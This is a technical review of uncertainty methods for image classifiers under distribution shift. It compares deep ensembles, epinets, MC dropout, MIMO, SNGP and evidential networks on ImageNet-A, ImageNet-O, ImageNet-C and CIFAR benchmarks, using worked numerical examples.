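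### Do ensembles add anything that a better network lacks?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to ensembles in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They accepted that an ensemble beats its own members on shifted images, but asked whether it also beats a single network that performs as well as the ensemble on ordinary images.

They started with disagreement, the quantity that is supposed to make ensembles special. For ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, they formed ensembles from five separately trained copies. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is zero when one label has probability 1. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

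ensemble's uncertainty = disagreement + average uncertainty of its members

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the labels. Suppose one network gives "rabbit" 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Each has an uncertainty of 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Their average prediction is 0.5 for each label, which has an uncertainty of 0.5. Disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.32.

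Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as earlier studies had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on both. The difference was around 1% in their main examples, and a few per cent or not statistically significant in most other cases. Larger gaps appeared occasionally, such as for one network design on CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, but they did not recur consistently across designs and datasets.

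If a clear photograph of a dog and a foggy one each leave an ensemble's members with an average uncertainty of 0.18, the result implies that the members will disagree about equally on both, so their disagreement can't show which photograph is foggy. Foggy photographs produce more disagreement overall only because more of them leave the individual networks unsure, and a single network's probabilities already contain that information.

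Exact Bayesian methods behave differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly, to 25 points between 0 and 5. It was much more uncertain about the curve between −5 and 0, where it had no data, than between 0 and 5, even at points with the same noise level. They therefore advise caution in treating disagreement among an ensemble's members as epistemic uncertainty.

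All their shifted images belonged to known classes, so the finding may not extend to unknown ones, such as a T. rex. Zamyatin and colleagues found the most disagreement on unknown classes, but they reported only averages and did not control for the members' own uncertainty. It is therefore unclear whether disagreement adds any information about unknown classes beyond that uncertainty.

### What disagreement predicts

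Disagreement does measure something useful, namely how much averaging helps. With the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, the relation is exact:

ensemble's Brier score = average Brier score of its members − disagreement

If the drawing in the example is a rabbit, the two networks score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. The ensemble scores 0.50, which is lower than that average by exactly the disagreement, 0.32.

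Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network improves predictions on the same images as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single wider network, a WideResNet. Both had almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (94.26% and 94.28%) and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes (86.10% and 86.26%). For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the WideResNet each improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18. The correlation between the two gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

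Some correlation is inevitable because both gains are measured from the same ResNet-18, and an image on which that network did badly leaves room for both alternatives to improve. To allow for this, the researchers also compared the gains of two ensembles, and those of two single networks. The gains of an ensemble and a wider network were about as similar as those of two ensembles or two single networks. In these tests, which covered only small photographs and two pairs of models, the ensemble and the wider network fixed largely the same mistakes.

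Finally, Abe and colleagues tested effective robustness by plotting hundreds of single networks and ensembles, including 78 ImageNet networks from Taori and colleagues' collection. On ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, one straight line explained 99.5% of the variation in error, and lines fitted separately to single networks and to ensembles had nearly the same slope. The pattern was the same for log-loss and the Brier score. Ensembles that mixed different designs didn't rise above the line, and neither did less compute-intensive substitutes such as Monte Carlo dropout.

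The comparison on corrupted images used four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types. Under the most severe corruption, single networks no longer followed a clear line, but the ensembles' scores still overlapped heavily with theirs. Calibration error was harder to compare, because a network's calibration on ordinary images predicts little about its calibration on shifted ones. Ensembles had some advantage in calibration error on CIFAR-10.1, but not on the other two dataset pairs.

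These results are compatible with the ensemble's success in the 2019 benchmark. A single network that matched the ensemble on ordinary photographs would have been harder to outperform, but that benchmark's ImageNet test didn't include one.

### Why averaging can resemble extra width

Abe and colleagues suspect that many of their findings arise because modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. A tiny example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network's hidden units are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights, choosing the smallest ones that fit the data exactly. There is one training image, and the network should output 1 for it:

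| | Units' outputs on the training image | Output weights | Units' outputs on a new image | Prediction for the new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Network 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| One network with all four units | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 3, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |

The ensemble of the first two networks predicts (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, the same as the single wider network. The two small networks disagree because each has only two random units. With many more units, their predictions would usually be closer together. Their disagreement therefore indicates how much a small network's prediction would change if it were wider, but it doesn't directly indicate whether 0.75 is the right answer for the new image.

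The match is exact in this example because there is only one training image and every unit outputs 1 or −1 on it. Real networks also train their hidden layers, so an ensemble and a wider network can learn different features. The example shows why the two might behave alike, but we need experiments to measure how closely they do.

### When an ensemble is still worth using

Abe and colleagues themselves describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network on both familiar and shifted images. The procedure is the same for any network design, and averaging provides a guarantee for log-loss that enlarging a network does not. Finding a single network that matches an ensemble can take much trial and error, and extra width alone may not be enough, as Ovadia and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

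The best single networks also need resources that few groups have. Gathering 5.4 billion captioned images is much harder than training a ResNet-50 five times, but someone has to do it only once. Bolya and colleagues have released their models, so a user can classify photographs of everyday objects zero-shot, or train one layer on top of the frozen network, with much less computation than training an ensemble from scratch takes. Ensembling makes more sense for images unlike those on the web, for which a suitable pretrained network may not exist.

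Abe and colleagues suggest choosing between an ensemble and a single network by comparing their performance under the same limits on weights and computation. They found no other reason to prefer an ensemble to a single network that performs equally well.

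## How the epinet and ensembles compared on the three test sets

Lu and colleagues compared epinets with plain ResNets and ensembles by plotting each score against the number of weights in the model. They concluded that epinets improved robustness more than "even very large ensembles" did, with much less computation. Their results support choosing an epinet over an ensemble when memory is limited. They are weaker evidence that an epinet represents uncertainty better, because most of the epinets were added to deeper, more accurate networks than the ensembles used.

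### The models

The networks came from Osband and colleagues, who had trained them on ordinary ImageNet photographs without trying to prepare them for distribution shift:

| Type | Models tested | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers | 25 to 65 million |
| ResNet with an epinet | one epinet on each of the four ResNets | 30 to 75 million |
| Ensemble | 1, 3, 10 and 30 ResNet-50s | 25 to 750 million |

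An ensemble of three ResNet-50s is about as large as the ResNet-200 with its epinet, and the ensemble of 30 is ten times larger. So when Lu and colleagues compare models of the same size, they must be comparing epinets with only the smallest ensembles.

For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, they kept only the raw scores for the 200 classes in each test and converted them to probabilities. They present most results as plots and give few exact values in the text.

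### ImageNet-A: better calibration, same accuracy

Adding an epinet to a ResNet barely changed its accuracy. Deeper ResNets were more accurate, with or without an epinet, but even the best epinet model classified less than 10% of the photographs correctly. Ensembles didn't become more accurate as they grew from one network to 30. Lu and colleagues note that the epinet wasn't designed for this problem, and they suspect that it needs a stronger prior.

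The epinet lowered the calibration error of its base ResNet. Lu and colleagues report that ensembling lowered it too, but by less than an epinet did at the same model size. The epinet also improved marginal log-loss slightly, though a deeper ResNet gave a similar improvement. Ensembles had no advantage in log-loss over other models of the same size.

The models' average confidence on ImageNet-A ranged from 34% to 42%. Lu and colleagues call this reasonable, and it is much lower than the 99% in some of the examples that Hendrycks and colleagues chose to illustrate the dataset. But the models were right less than 10% of the time, so their average confidence was at least 24 percentage points too high. Calibration error can't be smaller than this gap, because it averages the absolute gap in each confidence bin, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. Every model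 in the study was therefore poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, with a calibration error of at least about 0.24.

Lu and colleagues also measured a "failure rate", the share of photographs that a model got wrong with more than 95% confidence. It was below 5% for every model. Epinets had a lower failure rate than plain ResNets, and ensembles had the lowest. Lu and colleagues play down this last result because the ensembles' accuracy was much lower. However, lower accuracy makes a low failure rate harder to achieve, because a model that makes more mistakes has more chances to be confidently wrong.

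For someone mainly worried about confident mistakes, this result favours the ensemble. But a low failure rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a network that gave all 200 labels the same probability would have a failure rate of zero.

### ImageNet-O: a small lead near chance level

On ImageNet-O, epinets had the highest AUPR, followed by plain ResNets and then ensembles. All three improved with size, but Lu and colleagues describe even the epinet as not much better than random guessing, which gives an AUPR of 16.67%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that about a fifth of the images contain a known object, so small differences at this level are hard to interpret.

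The plain ResNets and the ensembles were more confident on average about images of unknown classes than about ordinary photographs of the 200 known classes. Epinets did slightly better, but their confidence scores hardly separated the two groups. As the base network got deeper, the ResNets and epinets became more confident about known classes and less confident about unknown ones.

The models were very confident on ImageNet-O but only moderately confident on ImageNet-A. Lu and colleagues suggest that a network may recognise some features of the correct class in an ImageNet-A photograph, and that these compete with the misleading features. An image of an unknown class has no correct label to compete for probability, so a few features might dominate the prediction.

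A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images. They could include a photograph in ImageNet-A even if the ResNet-50s spread their probability over many wrong labels, but they included an image in ImageNet-O only if a ResNet-50 was highly confident in a single label. A similar network is likely to be confident about the ImageNet-O images too, so we can't infer from the high average confidence on them how confident these models would be about a random unknown image.

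### ImageNet-C: little change from the epinet

On ImageNet-C, adding an epinet slightly improved calibration error but left mCE about the same and didn't improve marginal log-loss. The epinet's large advantage was in joint log-loss, as on ImageNet-A.

Larger ensembles had better marginal log-loss, but making a ResNet deeper improved both marginal log-loss and mCE more than enlarging an ensemble did. Osband and colleagues had found the same on ordinary photographs, so the ensembles' weaker results here may reflect how well they classify images in general and have little to do with corruption.

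Average confidence fell steadily for every type of model as the corruption became more severe, although none had trained on these corruptions. Confidence should fall in this case, but it fell for plain ResNets too, so the result isn't evidence for adding an epinet. It also doesn't show that confidence fell as fast as accuracy.

Lu and colleagues count 16 types of corruption, as Ovadia and colleagues did, whereas the standard ImageNet-C test has 15. Their mCE figures are therefore not exactly comparable with published ones. If a network's corruption error on the extra type were 20 points higher than its average on the other 15, its mCE would rise by 20 / 16 = 1.25 points. The extra type matters less for comparisons within the study, which tested every model on the same corruptions.

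### Why larger ensembles were worse calibrated

On ImageNet-C, calibration error rose as the ensembles grew. This is the most surprising result on that test set, because in the 2019 benchmark an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s had about a third of the calibration error of a single network on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

Lu and colleagues point to Rahaman and Thiery's finding that averaging can make confidence too low. This is more likely when the individual networks are not very overconfident to begin with, and the way Osband and colleagues trained their ResNets probably had that effect. Their label smoothing took a tenth of the target probability away from the correct label and spread it evenly over all 1,000 labels:

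target for the correct label = 0.9 + 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.9001

target for each other label = 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001

A network that fits these targets perfectly gives the correct label a probability of about 0.90, even for a clear photograph. Averaging several such networks lowers confidence further where they disagree.

The temperature results fit this explanation. Osband and colleagues had tuned temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the best temperatures for the ensembles were below 1, which raises confidence. When Lu and colleagues applied the tuned temperatures to ImageNet-C, ensembles of more than three networks became better calibrated, and their log-losses improved slightly. The ResNets and epinets got worse. This suggests that the larger ensembles, unlike the single networks, had been underconfident on corrupted photographs.

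On ImageNet-A, the tuned temperatures made every model worse, because they raised the confidence of models that were already far too confident on those photographs. On ImageNet-O, the AUPR rose by less than 2% of its original value, which is less than 0.4 percentage points for a model with an AUPR of 18%.

Label smoothing also affects how we should read the failure rates on ImageNet-A. After removing the 800 labels that aren't in the test, a prediction that matches the training targets gives its chosen label this probability:

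0.9001 / (0.9001 + 199 × 0.0001) = 0.978

The 95% threshold is therefore close to the highest confidence that training encouraged. This may partly explain why so few mistakes exceeded it.

The calibration results on ImageNet-C therefore depend on label smoothing, a training choice unrelated to epinets or ensembles. If the ResNet-50s had been more overconfident, averaging them might have improved calibration, as it did in 2019. Training the same ensembles with and without label smoothing would test this.

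### How much of the lead comes from the epinet

We can split an epinet model's lead over an ensemble into two parts:

epinet model − ensemble = (epinet model − its base ResNet) + (base ResNet − ensemble)

Only the first bracket measures the epinet's contribution, because the second compares a ResNet without an epinet to an ensemble.

The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues report for their own ResNets show how large the second part can be. On ImageNet-A, their ResNet-152 was right 6.05% of the time and their ResNet-50 2.17%. Lu and colleagues found that neither adding an epinet nor averaging more networks changed their models' accuracy. If the same is true of these ResNets, a ResNet-152 with an epinet would lead an ensemble of ResNet-50s by 3.88 percentage points, entirely because of its larger base network. On ImageNet-O, the same two ResNets differ by 1.8 points of AUPR without an epinet.

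A fairer way to read the study is to ask what each method does to the network it starts with:

| Score | Adding an epinet to a ResNet | Adding more ResNet-50s to a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A accuracy | about the same | no better |
| ImageNet-A calibration error | better | better |
| ImageNet-A marginal log-loss | slightly better | better |
| ImageNet-O AUPR | better, but near chance | better, but near chance |
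| ImageNet-C calibration error | slightly better | worse |
| ImageNet-C marginal log-loss | no better | better |

On this reading, neither method is better overall. For corrupted photographs, the epinet does better on calibration, though label smoothing complicates that comparison, and ensembling does better on log-loss. The table doesn't show the sizes of these effects, so we can't tell from it which method helps more when both help.

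The original comparison helps someone with enough memory for 75 million weights choose between three ResNet-50s and one ResNet-200 with an epinet. The ResNet-200 with an epinet did better on most of these scores. But this is mostly a reason to use a deeper ResNet, which is consistent with Abe and colleagues' view that a better single network can replace an ensemble.

### Filtering removes the photographs that averaging can fix

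Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs that two ResNet-50s misclassified, and every ensemble in the study consisted of ResNet-50s. Lu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason ensembling didn't raise accuracy.

To see why it might matter, suppose there are 100 candidate photographs. Every ResNet-50 fails on 80 of them. On each of the other 20, any given ResNet-50 has a 50% chance of being right, and its mistakes are independent of the other networks' mistakes. A large ensemble gets all 20 right, because the wrong answers are scattered over many labels. The researchers then keep only the photographs that both of their filter networks got wrong:

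| | All candidates | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs on which every ResNet-50 fails | 80 | 80 |
| Photographs on which a ResNet-50 is right half the time | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy of one new ResNet-50 | 10% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy of a large ensemble | 20% | 5.9% |

The filter discards three quarters of the photographs on which averaging can help and keeps all the others, so the ensemble's gain falls from 10 percentage points to about 3. A filter that uses more crops of each photograph, as the real one did, could reduce the gain further.

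ImageNet-A is a poor test for comparing a ResNet-200 with an ensemble of ResNet-50s. The deeper network can still recognise some of the 80 photographs that every ResNet-50 misclassifies, so the filter lowers its accuracy less. ImageNet-O has a similar bias because it contains images on which a ResNet-50 was confidently wrong. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence only when its members disagree.

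The bias doesn't explain all of the ensembles' poor results, since DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, which weren't used in the filtering, also did badly on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. Deeper ResNets still had the advantage in mCE and log-loss on ImageNet-C, which wasn't filtered. ImageNet-C is the fairest of the three sets for this comparison, and the epinet made the least difference on it.

### Single training runs

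Lu and colleagues left out error bars because the only randomness in their evaluation came from drawing values of the epistemic index, which had a negligible effect. They didn't measure how much the scores would vary with retraining. The study has only one network for each of the three deeper ResNets and one epinet for each base.

This is less of a problem for comparing an epinet with its own base. Both use the same frozen ResNet, so both benefit if that ResNet happened to turn out well. The epinet's random prior network could still help or hurt by chance. If an epinet made no real difference and each of the four comparisons were a coin toss, the epinets would do better in all four 1 time in 16. Small gains on all four networks would therefore be only moderate evidence that epinets help.

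Comparisons between a deep ResNet and an ensemble lack this protection because they share no weights. Osband and colleagues tuned the ResNets' learning rate, weight penalty and temperature on ResNet-50, then used the same settings for the deeper networks. If this affected the comparison, it probably helped the ensembles.

### The difference in computational cost

A ResNet-50 with an epinet needs about a seventeenth of the computation of the largest ensemble Lu and colleagues tested. That saving is smaller than the "orders of magnitude" they report, which would mean at least a hundredfold. By the earlier estimate, the ResNet-50 with an epinet needs as much computation for each photograph as about 1.8 ordinary ResNet-50 passes, while the ensemble of 30 needs 30 passes. With a ResNet-200, which needs almost four times as much computation as a ResNet-50, the saving over the same ensemble is only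 about sevenfold.

Training compute follows a similar pattern. An ensemble of 30 takes 30 × 90 = 2,700 passes through the training data, compared with 90 + 9 = 99 for a ResNet-50 and its epinet, a factor of about 27. The real difference in compute is larger, because training the epinet doesn't update the ResNet.

These savings are still large, and they would be larger against the 100-member ensemble in Osband and colleagues' original study. But a plain ResNet takes even less compute and has about the same accuracy and mCE as a ResNet with an epinet.

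### A like-for-like comparison

A better test would start with one network design, such as ResNet-200, and compare several ways of using it:

- a single ResNet-200
- the same ResNet-200 with its confidence lowered by a temperature
- the same ResNet-200 with an epinet
- an ensemble of ResNet-200s

The second option is needed because averaging over an epinet's versions tends to lower confidence, and almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration on ImageNet-A. Suppose a ResNet has an average confidence of 40% on ImageNet-A and is right 6% of the time. Using temperature scaling to lower its average confidence to 30% reduces the gap from 34 points to 24 without adding information about which photographs are unfamiliar.

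A researcher could separate the two effects by choosing the temperature so that the plain ResNet and the epinet model have the same average confidence on ordinary photographs. If the epinet model is then less confident than the ResNet on ImageNet-A, its confidence reflects something about those photographs that the ResNet's doesn't. If the two are equally confident there, adjusting the temperature could replace the epinet for this purpose.

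For the main comparison, each method should also have its own temperature, tuned on ordinary photographs. Otherwise the result depends partly on whether label smoothing suited one method better than another. Training every model several times would show whether the remaining differences are larger than the variation between runs.

An ensemble of ResNet-200s would be at less of a disadvantage on ImageNet-A than one of ResNet-50s, but the two networks still have closely related designs. Filtering new photographs with an unrelated network would reduce the bias against ResNets. For unknown classes, NINCO avoids two problems with ImageNet-O, whose images were selected for confident mistakes and sometimes contain known objects.

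Finally, the researcher could repeat the comparison with equal computation for each method, for example by comparing a ResNet-200 and its epinet with a small ensemble of shallower networks. This would show which method to use when computation is limited, while the tests on a fixed base network would show what the epinet contributes.

### No independent replication so far

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the study on all three test sets. A partial replication would be fairly easy because the trained ResNets and epinets are public. It would need no new training unless it included the ensembles.

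The closest later work is *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023), which includes an epistemic neural network in its comparison on ImageNet-O. They were evaluating their own method, which they report did better than both the epistemic neural network and deep ensembles. They trained all the competing models from scratch, whereas Osband and colleagues added an epinet to an already trained ResNet, so the comparison doesn't test whether adding an epinet improves a given ResNet.

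*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) also uses the epinet for comparison, but it combines 16 epinets, each with its own fixed random prior network, and uses an epistemic index with 10 components instead of the ImageNet epinet's 30. A result for this combination would reflect the effects of both the epinet and ensembling.

Other researchers have applied the epinet outside image classification. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds one to physics-informed neural networks, which learn solutions to physics equations. Such studies can show that the epinet is useful elsewhere, but the results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-C still depend on one set of trained models from the group that developed the method.

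## Whether other uncertainty methods do better under shift

The epinet made its base network's confidence slightly more reliable, but most of the mistakes remained. Other uncertainty methods have mostly done the same. Some reduce a ResNet-50's calibration error on corrupted photographs, and one has a lower calibration error than an ensemble, according to its developers. The benefits are smaller and less consistent in comparisons of many methods.

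### Several predictions from one network

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, one of the methods in the 2019 benchmark, averages several predictions from one network, each made with a different random subset of units switched off. Dropout is normally used only during training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 using it at prediction time too. The method stores one set of weights, but ten passes take as much computation as running an ensemble of ten networks.

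MIMO ("multi-input multi-output") gets several predictions from a single pass through a network. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that takes, say, three images at once and has three output layers. During training the images are unrelated, and each output layer learns to label its own image. Because the other two images don't help with that, the network develops three nearly separate subnetworks. To classify a new photograph, the user feeds in three copies and averages the three outputs. Using MIMO added only 0.03% to the number of weights in one CIFAR network.

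The separate training images are essential. When Havasi and colleagues gave all the output layers the same image, their predictions were almost identical. MIMO's subnetworks disagreed about as much as separately trained networks do, and more than BatchEnsemble's members did.

But the subnetworks share one network's capacity, so each gets worse as their number grows. *Ex uno plures* (2021) reports that even three subnetworks can significantly reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR. For ImageNet, Havasi and colleagues tested two subnetworks and let them share features by sometimes giving both the same training image. This uses the capacity better but makes the two less independent.

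### Distance from the training data

A classifier can map a T. rex to almost the same features as a triceratops, because its training doesn't require it to keep them apart. The output layer then can't detect that the T. rex is unfamiliar. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) is designed to prevent this by making distances between features reflect distances between images.

Each block of a ResNet adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Spectral normalization limits the weights so that g stretches distances by at most a factor c. If c is below 1, then for any two inputs:

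(1 − c) × distance before ≤ distance after ≤ (1 + c) × distance before

With c = 0.5, two images that start 10 units apart are between 5 and 15 units apart after one block. The guarantee weakens with depth. After 16 such blocks, the number in a ResNet-50, the lower limit is only 0.00015 units.

SNGP also replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. It therefore gives lower confidence to photographs with unusual features, much like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each image. It needs only one forward pass. Its weakness, as with the random-cosine priors for epistemic networks, is how it measures distance.

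### Uncertainty in the output layer

A heteroscedastic output layer predicts how noisy its scores are for each image, then averages the probabilities over that noise. If the score for "husky" exceeds the score for "malamute" by 3, "husky" gets a probability of 0.95. If the difference is instead equally likely to be 7 or −1, the average difference is still 3, but the probability falls to (0.999 + 0.269) / 2 = 0.63. The layer is meant for ambiguous or inconsistently labelled images, so it mainly represents aleatoric uncertainty.

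An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each label. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible predictions. With two labels, parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give each label an average probability of 0.5, but almost any prediction is plausible under the first, while only predictions close to 0.5 are plausible under the second. The total evidence is supposed to show how much the network has learned about images like the one it is classifying.

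Manchingal and colleagues developed random-set networks, which can assign weight to sets of labels. For example, a network might give 0.3 to "husky", 0.6 to "husky or malamute" and 0.1 to "any label". The probability of "husky" is then between 0.3 and 1, and the width of that range measures epistemic uncertainty. Credal ensembles derive similar ranges from several networks' predictions.

### Published results on ImageNet-C

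Researchers have tested most of these methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 as the base network, but they measured different things. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) tested SNGP with the procedure from the 2019 benchmark and averaged ten training runs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) mixed clean photographs with lightly corrupted ones (severity 2 of 5) and tested whether uncertainty was higher on the corrupted ones.

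| Method | Source | Compared with a plain network | Compared with a deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Ovadia and colleagues | lower calibration error, higher log-loss | worse on both |
| SNGP | *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* | lower calibration error | lower calibration error |
| MIMO | Havasi and colleagues | better accuracy, log-loss and calibration error | better for the same running time |
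| Heteroscedastic layer | Mucsányi and colleagues | worse at detecting corruption | worse at detecting corruption |
| Evidential network | Mucsányi and colleagues | better at detecting corruption | worse at detecting corruption |

The SNGP and MIMO results come from the methods' developers. SNGP's lead over the ensemble is in calibration error, and an ensemble of SNGP networks had the best log-loss, so averaging networks still helps. On ordinary photographs, Mucsányi and colleagues ranked SNGP only just ahead of the plain network in calibration and well behind the deep ensemble. They started from an already trained ResNet-50, which may explain part of the difference.

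Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) introduced *Uncertainty Baselines*, a shared code library meant to make such comparisons easier, with 19 methods and nine tasks. They measured accuracy and calibration error for eight methods on ImageNet, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. They left the methods' names off their plot so that it wouldn't be used to pick a winner, and directed readers to online leaderboards.

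The library standardises the code, but for ImageNet it uses the tuning from each method's own paper. Its contributors include developers of MIMO, SNGP, BatchEnsemble and the heteroscedastic layer, who are well placed to implement these methods properly, but their involvement means the library is not an independent test of them. Nado and colleagues themselves warn that when researchers later re-examine methods and correct flawed protocols or poor tuning, they often find that a simpler method works best.

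The random-set network's lead on ImageNet-O, which Manchingal and colleagues reported, is also a developers' result, and it says nothing about corrupted photographs.

### Single-pass methods as the shift grows

SNGP is one of several methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass, without sampling weights. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) noted in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers had tested these methods mainly on detecting unfamiliar images. They instead examined whether the uncertainty estimates could be used to identify wrong predictions as images became steadily more corrupted.

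They call this calibration, but they didn't measure calibration error, because most of the methods output an uncertainty score rather than a probability. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For error detection, this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so random scores get 0.5. If two wrong predictions have uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.3, and two right ones have 0.4 and 0.1, the wrong prediction is more uncertain in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

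The researchers trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on corrupted versions of both, with the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. For these they used corrupted photographs (Cityscapes-C) and simulated drives in which the sun gradually set or the rain got heavier (CARLA-C). These are the AUROCs over all levels of shift:

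| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU and MIR both measure how densely the training images fill the feature space around a new image. To keep the features informative, DDU uses spectral normalization, while MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input. Both usually did worse than the plain network's probabilities, and on the simulated drives DDU did worse than random scores.

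Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-pass method to consistently beat the plain network. In their results, SNGP beat it on the three corrupted sets but only matched it on CARLA-C. On a related measure that adjusts for accuracy, the plain network scored 0.818 on CARLA-C, higher than every other method, including the ensemble (0.812). The uncertainty methods therefore had almost no advantage on the most realistic shift in the study.

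DDU and similar methods had been competitive at detecting unfamiliar images, so their poor results here show how much that task differs from judging whether a prediction is correct. A classifier may label a slightly foggy photograph of a dog correctly, and a score that flags the photograph as unfamiliar would then wrongly mark the prediction as unreliable. Postels and colleagues argue that an image's position in feature space carries much information unrelated to whether the label is correct. This is less of a problem for SNGP, whose uncertainty comes from its predicted probabilities.

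They also tested each method on rotated handwritten digits, varying how strongly it constrained its features. Stronger constraints clearly helped MIR but not the distance-preserving methods. The researchers suspect that ordinary distances between pixel values mean little for images.

### Nineteen methods compared on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods, including MC dropout, SNGP, deep ensembles, two kinds of heteroscedastic output layer and two evidential networks. They could run 18 of them on ImageNet. They trained each one for another 50 passes through the data, starting from the same pretrained ResNet-50. They tuned every method on validation images, ran it five times, and tried up to 14 ways of turning its output into a single uncertainty score.

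They mainly asked whether any method could separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Twelve of the methods produce a range of plausible predictions for each image. A common formula splits the total uncertainty into the average entropy of those predictions (aleatoric) and the disagreement among them (epistemic). If the split worked, an ambiguous photograph of a familiar object would score high on the aleatoric part only.

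In practice, the two parts ranked the images in nearly the same order. Their rank correlation on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and a second formula separated them no better. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous photographs and networks therefore learn less about them. The researchers estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. Similarly, Abe and colleagues had found that disagreement among the members of an ensemble closely followed the members' individual uncertainty.

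One combination of separate methods came closer. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Its score had almost no relation to how much people disagreed about a photograph's label, and its correlation with the plain network's uncertainty was only 0.15. It was the best method at detecting lightly corrupted photographs, but it was the only one tuned on corruptions of that severity, and it lost its lead at the next severity. It was the worst at deciding which ordinary photographs to leave unclassified.

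Apart from the evidential networks, most methods detected mistakes on ordinary photographs about as well as the plain network, with an AUROC within 0.014 of its score. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. Mucsányi and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty estimates trained on large datasets are robust to shift.

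A constant AUROC can still leave a user with many more mistakes. Suppose a detector always flags 80% of wrong predictions and 20% of right ones:

| | Clean photographs | Severely corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong predictions per 1,000 | 800 right, 200 wrong | 250 right, 750 wrong |
| Predictions left after flagging | 640 right, 40 wrong | 200 right, 150 wrong |
| Accuracy of those left | 94% | 57% |

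The detector separates correct from incorrect predictions equally well in both columns, but 43% of the predictions it accepts on the corrupted photographs are wrong. The plain network's AUROC also held up, so this robustness does not come from adding an uncertainty method.

On CIFAR-10, error detection got worse along with accuracy. The rankings of the methods also differed greatly between the datasets, with a rank correlation below 0.5 on nine of the 13 tasks. The CIFAR results of Postels and colleagues, including the large lead of MC dropout over the plain network, are therefore limited evidence about ImageNet.

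### The dispute over evidential networks

Critics of evidential networks argue that labels alone can't teach a network how much evidence to report. The problem is visible in the loss that Sensoy and colleagues used in an influential version of the method, apart from its penalty term:

loss = squared error of the average prediction + variance of the plausible predictions

Suppose half the labels for a drawing are "rabbit" and half are "duck". The best average prediction is 0.5 for each, and the loss then depends only on the total of the two Dirichlet parameters. The loss is 0.667 for a total of 2, 0.524 for 20 and 0.502 for 200. A higher total represents more evidence, so the network can always lower its loss by increasing the evidence it outputs, regardless of how many labels it was trained on.

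Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty on misleading evidence, which stops the total evidence from growing without limit. But the total then depends on how strong a penalty the user chooses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2023 that the difficulty is general. They found that no loss function seems to reward accurate reports of epistemic uncertainty the way log-loss rewards accurate probabilities.

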